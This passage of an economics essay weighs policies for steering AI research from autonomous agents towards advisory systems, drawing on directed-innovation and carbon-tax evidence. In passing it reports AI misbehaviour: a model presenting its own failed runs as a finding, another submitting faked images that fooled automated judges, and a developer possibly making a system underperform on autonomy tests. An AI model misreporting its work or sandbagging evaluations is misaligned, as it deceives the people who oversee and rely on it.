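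For automation, Acemoglu estimated a τ of 7%, starting from the finding that workers who lose their jobs earn about 15% less afterwards. With σ at 1.69 and δ at 0.23, the exponent is about 2.8, so the best ratio is 0.93 to the power of 2.8, or 82% of the market's. Moving from the market's ratio to the best one would be worth about 1% of consumption, or 0.2% if only half of workers earn rents. By Acemoglu's figures, the lost rents justify some steering, but the benefit is modest.

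The energy estimates depend heavily on whose losses count. If carbon emissions harmed only Americans, τ would be 13%, and in one estimate the best ratio of dirty to clean technology would be 44% of the market's. Counting damage to the whole world raises τ to 94%, and the best policy nearly ends research on fossil fuels. The same choice arises with AI agents, whose accidents can hurt people in other countries who never used them. Acemoglu did not estimate τ for agents. If it were 20%, with the same σ and δ as for automation, the best ratio of agents to less agentic systems would be 54% of the market's. For loss of control, τ would depend mainly on the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about that probability.

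Acemoglu left professional fads out of these calculations because it is hard to tell objectively whether researchers' enthusiasm for a subject is a fad. In 2026, he and his co-authors made the AGI ideal one of their main explanations without offering a way to measure its effect. An official who relied on that explanation would have to judge which researchers were mistaken about their own field, whereas charging for a measurable harm doesn't require that judgement.

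Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, give a different condition for steering research because they are concerned with how income is shared. A government that could compensate losers cheaply would have little reason to steer research to protect workers, since it could let companies develop whatever produced the most and then share out the gains. Steering is worth more where safety nets are less efficient. Korinek and Stiglitz favour innovations that complement labour, and also consider how well paid the affected workers are and how much of the industry's income goes to labour.

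These economists don't always agree on which products to favour. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Anton Korinek recommends augmented-reality devices that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks step by step. The Aviation Maintenance Automator closely fits that description. Korinek sees a gain for less-skilled workers, while Acemoglu and colleagues see a loss for the mechanics whose training is no longer scarce. A programme to fund worker-friendly AI would have to choose between these views.

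### If general AI is close

In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, steering becomes more valuable as technology starts to devalue labour, but past a certain point steering becomes less valuable and the best policy relies more on redistribution. The case for steering on behalf of workers therefore depends on how soon AI can do most jobs.

In February 2026 Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson considered AGI distant, though they did not rule it out. They expected AI to do better as a partner than as a replacement, because an automated system has to be almost flawless while an adviser can be useful despite mistakes. In one of their examples, customers talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish. By the end of the year their judgement looked too confident, at least for software, where customers were paying for unsupervised agents that still made mistakes. The forecast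 held up better in hospitals, classrooms and workshops, where much expert work still depended on people.

Faster AI progress weakens the economic argument for steering but strengthens the safety argument. A company that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to build a tool for electricians, and a government that expects the same might do better to prepare for redistribution. But more capable agents can also do more damage when they go wrong, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. Someone who finds *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* unconvincing because AGI is near therefore has, if anything, more reason to worry about autonomous agents.

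### What a government would have to know

The University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans replied to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson in his Substack newsletter within weeks. He thinks their goal is contradictory, because expertise earns a premium by being scarce, and a technology that gives more people a skill tends to make that skill less valuable. Universal schooling made literacy less valuable in this way, and nobody calls that bad for workers. Gans also complains that they never clearly identify something the market fails to price, such as pollution, and that their nine policies have no obvious connection to any such failure.

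The first criticism is strong, as the dispute over step-by-step guidance suggests. The second is partly unfair, because rents are a specific market failure and Acemoglu had already estimated their effect. Both criticisms are weaker against a policy aimed at autonomy. A regulator can define autonomy without deciding what is good for workers, for example by how many steps a system takes before it needs approval. The unpriced harm is also easier to identify, because when an agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim is an outsider. But the definition works better for products than for research. The same language model can power an adviser or an agent, so an official funding "less agentic" research would still face Gans's first objection.

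Other critics doubt that governments could choose well even with a clear target. *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, argues that to discourage AI that replaces workers for little gain, officials would have to predict whether a product will help staff or replace them, how much more the firm will produce, and whether jobs will appear in other industries. They would also have to guess which later inventions might depend on it. Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, called it "a solution seeking a problem". Mechanical telephone switches put many women operators out of work, and those who found other jobs often earned less. But younger women found work elsewhere, and the switches led to today's digital networks. EIG would help displaced workers and not try to steer the technology. It does not object to research grants,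 which in its view do not require forecasts about the labour market. It also warns that the largest AI companies, which have more expertise than their regulators, might write the rules to keep out competitors.

*The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) adds an argument associated with Friedrich Hayek, that businesses close to the market know more than planners. It predicts that productivity will rise and that higher wages will follow "eventually". Wages can take a long time to rise, however. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century.

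Businesses know more than officials about what their customers want. They have much less reason to find out how much an accident would harm strangers, and market prices don't reflect that harm. A government trying to reduce it could skip most of the forecasts on EIG's list, since it wouldn't need to know how agents affect employment. It would still need to consider which inventions might be lost, because work on agents might lead to much safer agents. The telephone example also assumes that society can absorb a mistake and adjust over a generation. That is reasonable for job losses and most accidents, but people might not get the chance to adjust if they could no longer stop an AI system.

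Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus describe the knowledge problem more precisely in an abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution (2017). They find that competition misdirects research because firms race towards easy projects and capture only part of the value of their inventions. But a policy that fully corrected this would have to take account of inventions that nobody made because firms pursued other projects. Ordinary patents and prizes cannot do that, and may leave society worse off than no policy at all. So an economist can believe that competition misdirects research and still oppose a prize for less agentic AI.

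### When more research on the harmful technology makes sense

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, examines a case in which scientists choose between two technologies that are equally likely to be harmful, and people can discover the harm only through use. Gans finds that a government should sometimes put more research into a technology after learning that it is harmful.

For example, suppose each successful round of research adds 10 to a technology's value, and a harmful technology causes 14 in damage. A harmful technology isn't worth using after one success, but after two it is worth 20 − 14, or 6. Now suppose the leading technology has had one success and turned out to be harmful, while its rival has had none. If the rival has a 20% chance of being harmful, one success would make it worth 10 − 0.2 × 14, or 7.2 on average. That is more than 6, so most scientists should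 switch to the rival. If the chance is 40%, the rival would be worth only 4.4, so most should stay with the harmful technology, which Gans calls doubling down.

The same model ranks some government interventions. Banning research on a harmful technology does worse than banning its use, because people keep using the existing version. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use. Making companies pay for harm after it happens often does better than restrictions imposed in advance.

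The model is a reasonable guide to everyday accidents with agents, such as a leaked file or a botched order. The losses are limited, people learn about them by using the product, and a better agent may be worth its occasional damage. The result still depends on how safe the alternative is. Someone who accepts Bengio's argument that a pure predictor is unlikely to acquire goals would assign the predictor a low chance of harm, and switching to one would then be better under the model.

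Loss of control violates the model's assumptions. Gans assumes that the damage is at most twice the gain from one successful round of research. If the damage were 50 instead of 14, the harmful technology would still be far from worth using after two successes, so there would be no reason to research it further. The basic model also holds the damage constant as the technology improves, but a more capable agent could probably do more harm. And in the model, the government can learn from the first harm and choose again, which might be impossible after a loss of control.

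### Changing direction without the state

Unger and Narayanan want AI to change direction from the bottom up, through the market. They blame the present emphasis on automation partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science, including what universities teach. They want researchers to work on the technical problems of collaboration, which the field tends to neglect. They also report that a small but growing number of businesses have become interested after disappointing attempts at full automation, though they give no figures.

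This approach avoids most of the objections from Gans and EIG, because no official has to choose a technology. Companies would try collaborative agents and keep the ones that worked. The approach would work well if the bias towards automation is mainly a mistake, because companies that corrected it would earn more. It would do less about rents, because replacing a well-paid worker with a machine can raise a firm's profit even when the machine costs the economy more than it saves.

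Harm to outsiders would also remain. A white box agent lets its user catch errors, including some that would have hurt other people. But customers will pay for that openness only as far as it helps them, and many will choose an unsupervised agent where it is cheaper and the risk falls on strangers.

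## Whether less agentic systems can take the place of agents

A customer who finds an unsupervised agent too expensive or too risky may settle for a system that only advises, or may have no real alternative. In the energy model, the elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one option can replace the other, and it determines whether a temporary subsidy can redirect research permanently. Applying the model to AI first requires working out what customers buy.

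### What a buyer compares

Clean and dirty power stations deliver the same product, electricity, but an agent does more of the work than an adviser towards a finished program, report or diagnosis. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) defines an agent as a system that delivers a completed product without anyone intervening along the way. An adviser leaves much of the work to a person, so the buyer is choosing between an agent with some checking and an adviser with a good deal of human labour.

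Because of that labour, it is hard to promote advisers by making the software cheaper. Suppose a job takes someone 10 hours at $40 an hour, plus $20 for an adviser. Making the adviser free would cut the total from $420 to $400. If ε is 3, buyers would increase their use of advised work relative to agents by only about 16%. Improving the adviser to save two of the ten hours instead would increase it by nearly 90%.

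Economists do not seem to have published an estimate of ε between agents and less agentic systems. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) comes closest, with an elasticity between the goods of two industries that use AI, such as software and devices. To estimate ε between AI designs, an economist would need to see the relative price of agents change while their quality stayed the same. AI companies tend to change both at once, and one subscription often covers both a chatbot and an agent.

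Usage data can't fill the gap. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, compares the company's agent, Codex, with its chatbot, ChatGPT. In June 2026 Codex produced 99.8% of the two products' output for OpenAI's own staff, 63.3% for other organisations and 16.5% for individuals, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes. If tokens measured useful work, the energy model with ε at 3 would imply that the chatbot was 4% as productive as the agent for OpenAI's staff, 76% as productive for other organisations and more than twice as productive for individuals. All three groups had the same products, but they differed in their jobs, their habits and the files they could connect. Agents also write a lot of text per job, and only 17.3% of organisational users had used Codex in the previous four weeks.

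The same study does show that agents can replace advisers. Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for work inside OpenAI, where staff know the product well and face no usage limits. A policy of redirection needs advisers to replace agents, and the evidence for that is less encouraging. More than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week, which would be difficult if they had to approve every step. Johnston and colleagues also describe a study in which Yang and colleagues compared two products from the search company Perplexity on matched tasks. The more autonomous product finished sooner. People also attempted a wider range of tasks with it, and an adviser cannot replace an agent in work that people would not otherwise have tried.

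### Why advisers might lose

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed Google Maps as a model for safe advanced AI. It calculates the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would also drive it. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly any software, and he expected general AI to arrive as a tool. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replied that tools would lose to agents because agents are more useful and learn better.

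The first half of the argument begins with speed. If an AI system takes an hour to do a job and a person takes another hour to approve it, removing the person doubles the pace. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 66 minutes with the person and six without, so removing the person makes it eleven times faster. Human approval takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster, even if the person works as quickly as ever. Branwen adds that people want results rather than advice. A driver, for example, wants directions only as a means of arriving.

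People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the human mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. According to Branwen, by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, and the human's main remaining job was to prepare openings.

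A little arithmetic shows why this can happen without the human getting any worse. Let p be the share of cases that the AI gets right alone, c the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. The team is right in

p + c(1 − p) − wp

of cases. Take a reviewer who corrects half the errors and overrules a tenth of the right answers. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the team is right 74% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the team manages only 88%. This reviewer stops helping once the AI passes 83%.

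The second half of Branwen's argument, about learning, starts with a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool. The agent can always choose to only answer questions, and it does better whenever some other action would help. Branwen notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. Branwen then lists actions that improve learning itself, such as choosing which parts of an input to examine, how long to think, which examples to study and which experiments to run. In a textbook problem, a learner that picks its own examples needs roughly 7 to reach the accuracy it would get from about 100 random ones. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself.

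But most of those actions are harmless. A model that chooses which part of a picture to look at isn't pursuing an open-ended goal, and Aguirre lists AlphaGo as an acceptable system even though it used self-play. The learning argument is strong against a tool that can never select data or test an idea, but much weaker against one that does so within a fixed task and leaves everything else to people.

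The argument also differs from a claim that ε is low. A low ε means only that buyers rarely switch, not that one product is inferior, as "poor substitute" implies in everyday speech. If an agent can do everything an adviser does and more, buyers will readily switch to the agent, which looks like a high ε combined with a large technology gap. In the energy model, that combination requires a very large subsidy at first but allows a lasting switch once the favoured technology catches up. Branwen disputes the second part because equal research effort might never close the gap if agency itself improves learning.

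### How quickly the gap is changing

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how many real freelance projects, from architecture to video, agents can complete as well as a professional did. The 240 projects took people 28.9 hours on average. Human evaluators compared each agent's result with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the record was 16.1%, according to Xinzhiyuan's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, and in November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

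These scores compare agents with unaided people, so they don't show how much an adviser would help. The following rough estimates assume that checking an agent's work takes two hours and that a person has to redo each failed project from scratch, at the average length. At a 2.5% success rate, using the agent would take 30.2 human hours per project, more than a freelancer would need alone. At 41.3%, it would take 19.0 hours, about the same as the 19.3 hours a freelancer would need with an adviser that saved a third of their time. If agents reached 70%, the figure would fall to 10.7 hours, and an adviser would have to save 63% of the freelancer's time to match it.

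For this purpose, the index probably favors agents slightly, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required interaction with people. A system that advises a professional might do best on such projects.

Protein design is a test of whether narrow tools can take the place of general agents. Until recently it was done mainly with specialised models such as RFdiffusion, which biologists use to generate new protein shapes. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code. Of 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, 35, or 10.9%, bound to their targets in the laboratory. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), compared this with the 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper. In a computer test of designing proteins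 around a required structural feature, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins, found that 26.8% of 1,320 designs by Anthropic's Claude bound to their targets.

The hit rates come from different targets, so they can't be used to rank the models. Some specialised systems have done far better on other molecules. *Latent-X* (2025), for example, reported rates above 90% for macrocyclic peptides, which are short, ring-shaped chains of amino acids. Training a general model for a specialised task can also weaken its other abilities. When Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, taught a general language model to predict protein structures, its score on a set of general-knowledge questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%. Even so, anyone planning to redirect research towards narrow scientific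 tools can no longer assume that general models won't be used for the same tasks.

The protein results are more relevant to generality than to autonomy, since a general model could propose a protein and leave a chemist to decide whether to make it. The results weaken the case for the narrowest kind of tool AI much more than the case for a general adviser.

### Where human judgement still earns its cost

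*Keep The Future Human* is more optimistic about tools. Aguirre argues that giving powerful instruments to the nuclear physicists and medical researchers the world already has would speed up science without replacing them. If general agents offer some enormous benefit that tools can't, people can still get it later, once someone knows how to build agents safely. Waiting would mostly delay that benefit, while rushing could have irreversible consequences.

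That argument is about what humanity would lose, which differs from what a single customer would lose, so Aguirre and Branwen could both be right. A ban on the most autonomous systems would only require tools to be good enough, while a subsidy works only if customers choose to give up agents that may be faster and cheaper.

Much of science consists of choosing what to test next, so Branwen's point about learning is a possible objection to the scientific role that Bengio and colleagues foresee for their predictor. However, a predictor can estimate how much each possible experiment would reveal, and a scientist can run the most informative one. This keeps much of the advantage of active learning without giving the AI a goal. Waiting for a human to make each decision adds little delay if an experiment takes three weeks, but it slows research greatly if the experiment runs on a computer in three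 seconds.

Trustworthy probabilities could also make reviewers more useful. In the earlier arithmetic, the reviewer did harm mainly by overruling right answers. If the reviewer could trust a predictor's confidence, it could leave the confident answers alone. Reducing the share of right answers it overrules from 10% to 1% would mean that it stops helping only when 98% of the original answers are right, rather than 83%.

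Much professional work is still below that point. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave leading models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models met 65% of the requirements an employee would have to meet, and that their output on every task would have needed revision or been rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models. A researcher would probably have caught that in minutes. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newest models also fell short of the standard.

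Agents are also inconsistent. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) found that an agent that completed a computer task once could fail when it repeated the task. This was partly because instructions were ambiguous, and they recommend letting agents ask for clarification. A second AI cannot always check the work. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI, tried automated judges in July, and the judges overrated GPT-5.5's success nearly threefold, according to Xinzhiyuan. The same model had submitted faked images of a 3D design, which a judge could detect only by opening the design file.

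These findings support keeping a person involved, but they don't show that a person deciding with an AI's advice can match an agent over time. Neither Epoch nor the Remote Labor Index tested people with an adviser against agents alone on the same tasks. Epoch's experience also suggests that the advantage of involving a person can end as models improve. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch has since partly automated that work. Advisers may remain good substitutes for agents in some tasks but not in others, so a single ε for the whole economy would average very different markets.

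### When better advisers sell more agents

Agents and advisers can be parts of one product, although both sides of that dispute treat them as rivals. In OpenAI's first protein experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates to test, so improving the specialised models would have made the general model more useful.

The July record on the Remote Labor Index came from a similar combination. One agent did the work, while another acted as a demanding client. The second agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent them back for changes until it approved them or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety thought this loop turned extra spending into better work. The reviewer mostly gave criticism, which seems like a job for a less agentic system, but that criticism helped another AI finish projects without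 people.

*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that language models that plan well look harmless as tools but will make agents much stronger once someone connects the two. It therefore considers speeding up agents and slowing down planning tools, so that the first influential agents arrive while they are weak. Capable agents have since arrived, so there is now little to gain from that plan. The mechanism still matters for subsidies, because public money for better prediction could increase demand for agents.

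How much a better predictor increases the use of agents depends on what stops people from using them now. If customers hold back because agents reason badly, a better predictor removes the obstacle. It changes much less if they hold back because nobody will accept liability for an agent's actions. A funder could require that the predictor's weights stay private and that it not be sold as a component, but the funder would then give up much of the revenue and some of the safety benefit of guardrails.

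### Telling an agent from an adviser

How agentic a language model is depends partly on the software around it, so a government can't measure this at the source the way it can count coal's carbon at the mine. To turn a model into a simple agent, a programmer writes a loop that sends the model a goal, carries out the command in its reply, adds the result to the conversation and asks for the next command. This takes a few dozen lines of code and no new training. The agent may be unreliable with a weak model, but with a strong one it can work for hours.

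An AI that only gives advice may even recommend being turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, an online essay, describes asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The AI itself may be the most effective resource, so the best plan could be to let it act.

Officials would need some feature that they could observe. The table compares three.

| Feature | What an inspector would examine | An easy way around it | What it would catch by mistake |
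|---|---|---|---|
| Training on long tasks | Training records and practice environments | Train on short steps and join them together later | Models that reason at length about mathematics but only give answers |
| Permissions | Whether the system can run code, send messages or spend money | Sell the model alone and let the customer's software act | An adviser that runs a search or a calculation |
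| Length of unattended runs | Logs of steps and human approvals | Split a job into short runs that pass notes to each other | A slow forecast or simulation |

Training records reveal the most about what a developer intended, but a model can pick up agent-like behaviour without being trained to take actions. Branwen took this possibility more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, even if its engineers don't intend it. If that is right, a rule about training on long tasks would miss some of the systems it was meant to cover.

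Permissions are easier to check while a system is in use, but they are also the feature most open to honest disagreement, because advisory systems also take actions. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of exchanges with Codex, an agent, and 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT, a chatbot, used at least one outside tool. A rule that treated any tool use as agency would therefore miss about two-fifths of the Codex exchanges and include more than a fifth of the ChatGPT exchanges. A list of particular actions, such as making payments or changing files on someone else's computer, would work better, though officials would have to keep it up to date.

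Time limits weaken as models speed up. Fable 5.2's optional fast mode writes up to 2.5 times as quickly as its normal mode, so it could write that much more within a one-hour limit. Counting steps avoids this problem but gives developers a reason to pack more into each step. Required approvals can also fail, because a tired employee can approve two hundred requests a day without checking them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI augments a person who still uses their experience to direct the work and vouch for it, but replaces one who has stopped checking. The same software may therefore augment one employee and replace another.

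Another option is to measure what a system can finish alone. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex class of tasks it completes from start to finish with acceptable reliability. It is hard to inflate this measure, but a developer facing a penalty could make its system underperform in the test. The measure would also rate a better model as more autonomous even if its permissions had not changed, so a policy based on it would discourage capable advisers as well as capable agents.

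These problems are worse for research than for products, because a hospital or bank at least knows which actions its software can take and keeps logs.

### Medical diagnosis in three markets

In medicine, one adviser could have all three relationships. A predictor might read a patient's records and give a doctor a list of likely illnesses with probabilities, while an agent might question the patient, order tests and decide on a diagnosis by itself. The figures below are invented.

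In a well-staffed hospital, an agent and a predictor used by a doctor could be close substitutes. Say the agent costs $20 per patient, and the predictor plus ten minutes of a doctor's time costs $45. If both are equally accurate, the hospital prefers the agent. A charge of $30 per patient for the agent's expected errors would reverse the choice, and so would a better predictor that cut the doctor's time to three minutes. Small differences in cost or accuracy would therefore move many patients from one system to the other, and research would shift toward the system that gained them.

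A rural clinic with no doctor at night can't use a system that advises doctors, so a cheaper or more accurate predictor would change almost nothing there. The clinic can either use the agent or send patients home until morning. A subsidy for advisory systems could transform hospitals while agents kept spreading in places like this, and a heavy charge on agents would leave some patients with no diagnosis. A predictor designed for nurses might recover part of this market, and building one is a more specific research goal than "less agentic AI".

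The predictor might also become a component of the agent, in which case public funding for a less agentic system could increase demand for an autonomous one. Suppose the agent must read a scan correctly, which it does 90% of the time, and then has a 95% chance of handling the remaining steps correctly. It succeeds with 85.5% of patients, so if the hospital requires 90%, it won't use the agent. If the agent used a publicly funded predictor that reads 98% of scans correctly, its success rate would rise to 93.1%, and the hospital would buy it.

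Medicine has one advantage for a government that wants to keep these uses apart. Many countries already restrict who may prescribe a drug or order a scan, so a regulator could withhold those permissions from software without deciding whether the model inside is an agent. Few such restrictions apply to programming or freelance design, where anyone may do the work and any customer may accept it.

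## Taxes, carbon prices and legal liability

A charge of $30 per patient was enough to make the imagined hospital give up its agent. Taxes and liability rules affect research through many such decisions. Economists have measured how much inventors respond to energy prices, which oil shocks and fuel taxes have moved for half a century.

### What dearer energy did to invention

Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, took their evidence from Sears catalogues, which listed each model's features and selling price. They collected data on 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters from 1958 to 1993. For each product, they estimated how much more it cost to build a model that used less energy, and how that extra cost changed over time. This let them distinguish new technology from changes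 in what manufacturers chose to sell.

Higher energy prices led manufacturers to sell more of the efficient models they already knew how to make. Higher prices also lowered the cost of making air conditioners more efficient, though not water heaters, but did not speed up technical progress overall.

| Product | Rise in efficiency, 1973–1993 | Share due to energy prices | Share due to efficiency standards | Share due to neither |
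|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 30% | 28% | 24% | 43% |
| Central air conditioners (to 1988) | 59% | 27% | No standards yet | 62% |
| Gas water heaters | 11% | 46% | 68% | −10% |

The shares don't add up to 100% because the effects interact. For room air conditioners, the estimated response to prices was practically zero until the American government began requiring energy labels in 1980. A cost that buyers can't see does little to change designs, and AI products carry no label showing how often they cause harm.

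*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) studied invention more directly, using American patents from 1970 to 1994. It covered eleven fields, including solar energy, heat pumps and the continuous casting of metal, according to *Fueling the innovative process*, a later study of car technology. Popp used citations between patents to judge how useful the existing knowledge in each field was. Inventors patented more energy-saving technology when energy was expensive and when they had better knowledge to build on.

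*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) reports that Popp's short-run elasticity was 0.06, so a 10% rise in energy prices increased the energy-saving share of patents by only about 0.6%. It also points out that Popp's method relies on national totals, which can't easily separate the effect of energy prices from everything else that happened to the economy in the same years.

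### Car makers and the price of fuel

Aghion and colleagues therefore compared individual firms. They took car patents from a database that covers 80 patent offices and kept only the "triadic" ones, those filed in Europe, Japan and the United States. Inventors rarely pay for protection in all three places unless they expect an invention to be valuable. The sample contained 6,419 clean patents, on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and 18,652 dirty ones, on internal combustion engines. The owners were 2,427 companies and 996 individuals.

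All car makers face roughly the same world oil price, but countries tax fuel differently and change their taxes at different times. A German tax rise matters more to a company that sells mostly in Germany than to one that sells mostly in the United States. Aghion and colleagues therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each firm, weighting each country's price by the share of the firm's patents filed there between 1965 and 1985 and by the size of the country's economy. The weights predate the years they studied, 1986 to 2005, so a firm's later research can't have influenced them. They then tested whether firms whose fuel price rose faster also moved further towards clean technology.

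These firms did shift toward clean research as fuel prices rose. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones a year later. The changes for a 10% higher fuel tax were smaller, at 4% and 2%, because tax is only part of the price drivers pay.

The dirty patents include grey innovations, such as electronic fuel injection that wastes less petrol. When Aghion and colleagues separated these out, a 10% higher fuel price was associated with 8% more clean patents, 3% more grey patents and 8% fewer purely dirty ones. The grey estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Theory doesn't clearly predict the effect on grey research, since expensive fuel shrinks the market for petrol cars but makes every litre saved worth more.

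The car study also measured path dependence. The next table shows how a firm's patents changed when the stock of earlier research was 10% larger. "Nearby" means in the countries where the firm's inventors worked.

| 10% more of this earlier research | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own clean research | +3.1% | No clear change |
| The firm's own dirty research | +1.4% | +5.6% |
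| Other firms' clean research nearby | +2.7% | −0.9% |
| Other firms' dirty research nearby | −1.7% | +1.5% |

Experience with petrol engines helped firms invent clean cars, but it was four times as helpful for inventing more petrol engines. A finer breakdown suggests that the help for clean cars came from "grey" research, which aims to make petrol engines more fuel-efficient, and that other petrol-engine research contributed nothing. These estimates are imprecise, but work on fuel efficiency may have prepared some firms for electric cars.

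Aghion and colleagues then projected the estimates forward from 2005. With fuel prices unchanged, the world's stock of clean car knowledge would overtake the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent 10% rise in fuel prices worldwide would not move that date before 2030, but a 40% rise would move it to 2020. If the higher prices also cut annual growth in income per person by a quarter of a percentage point, clean knowledge would take the lead two years later.

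On the main estimates, a 40% rise would increase clean patents by 39% and cut dirty ones by 17%. Clean patents were already at 60% of dirty ones in 2005, so the two yearly totals would soon have been about equal. Even a rise of that size took 15 years because clean technology also had to catch up with decades of accumulated engine research. Path dependence also strengthened the tax's effect over time. When Aghion and colleagues held the knowledge stocks at their 2005 levels, the same 40% rise achieved much less.

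The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. With a common alternative method, the estimated effect of fuel prices on clean patents fell to a fifth of the main estimate and could have been due to chance, while the effect on dirty patents became implausibly large. Patents also record inventions rather than emissions, and an electric car's emissions depend on the power stations that charge it.

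For AI, the amount of existing research on alternatives to agents matters more than the exact elasticity, because a price rise multiplies research that is already under way. Clean car research was already a large field in 2005. Dugoua and Gerarden followed individual inventors of clean electricity technology as natural gas prices changed, in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*. Most of the extra clean invention came from people who were already working on it, and newcomers responded less. If AI researchers behave like energy inventors, a charge on agents would at first lead to somewhat more work from small groups such as LawZero's.

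### The EU carbon market

Since 2005 the European Union has required power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The rules apply to installations above a certain size, so one firm may need permits while a similar firm with slightly smaller boilers does not. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared such pairs in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016). They found that the permit market had raised low-carbon patenting among regulated firms by as much as 10% without reducing their other patenting, and had no visible effect on firms outside it. Because regulated firms hold a small share of Europe's low-carbon patents, the total rose by just under 1%.

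Calel's later study of British firms, *Adopt or Innovate* (2020), also found more low-carbon patents and more research spending, but no clear short-term fall in firms' carbon emissions per unit of output. Permits were cheap for much of the period that both studies cover, so the studies provide little evidence about the effects of a high carbon price.

The scheme had no effect on companies outside it, and AI policy could have the same problem. Many of the companies that invent low-carbon equipment sell it to regulated firms and don't need permits themselves. In AI, the businesses that use agents may pay for accidents while the companies that train the models decide what to research. Charging the users would redirect research only if the developers noticed that they were losing customers.

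### What a government could tax in AI

AI has no single equivalent of carbon to tax. A government could tax the computing power used for training, the tokens a model produces, or long runs without human approval. It could instead leave all of these untaxed and make companies pay for harm when it happens.

| What the company pays for | Would agents pay more than advisers? | What else it would discourage |
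|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Hardly, if both use the same model | All large models, including predictors |
| Tokens | Usually, because agents write more per job | Advisers that reason at length |
| Long unattended runs | Yes | Slow forecasts and simulations |
| Harm | Yes, if agents do more of it | Bad advice |

A tax on training would mostly make all AI more expensive. A company that sells one model as both a chatbot and an agent would pay the same tax whichever product it improved. The tax would raise the cost of agents more only because of the extra training that teaches a model to act.

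Taxing the computing power behind every kind of AI would be like taxing petrol and electricity together. In their car study, Aghion and colleagues found that expensive electricity discouraged clean patents nearly as strongly as expensive petrol encouraged them, although the electricity estimate was rough. A 10% rise in the price of fuel alone went with about 13% more clean patents. If electricity had risen by 10% as well, the gain would have been under 3%.

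Tokens are a better tax base, because an agent typically uses many more of them per job than an adviser does. If an agent uses 30 million tokens at $2 per million, and someone paid $40 an hour spends half an hour checking its work, the job costs $80. With an adviser that uses 1 million tokens and two hours of the same person's time, it costs $82. A 50% tax on tokens would raise the agent's cost to $110 and the adviser's to only $83.

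The adviser would lose that advantage if tokens became cheaper. At a tenth of the token price, the taxed agent would cost $29 and the adviser just over $80. A tax fixed in dollars per token would remain more effective as prices fell, but it would also fall on systems that are not agents. A predictor like Scientist AI, which weighs many theories before it answers, could use as many tokens as an agent.

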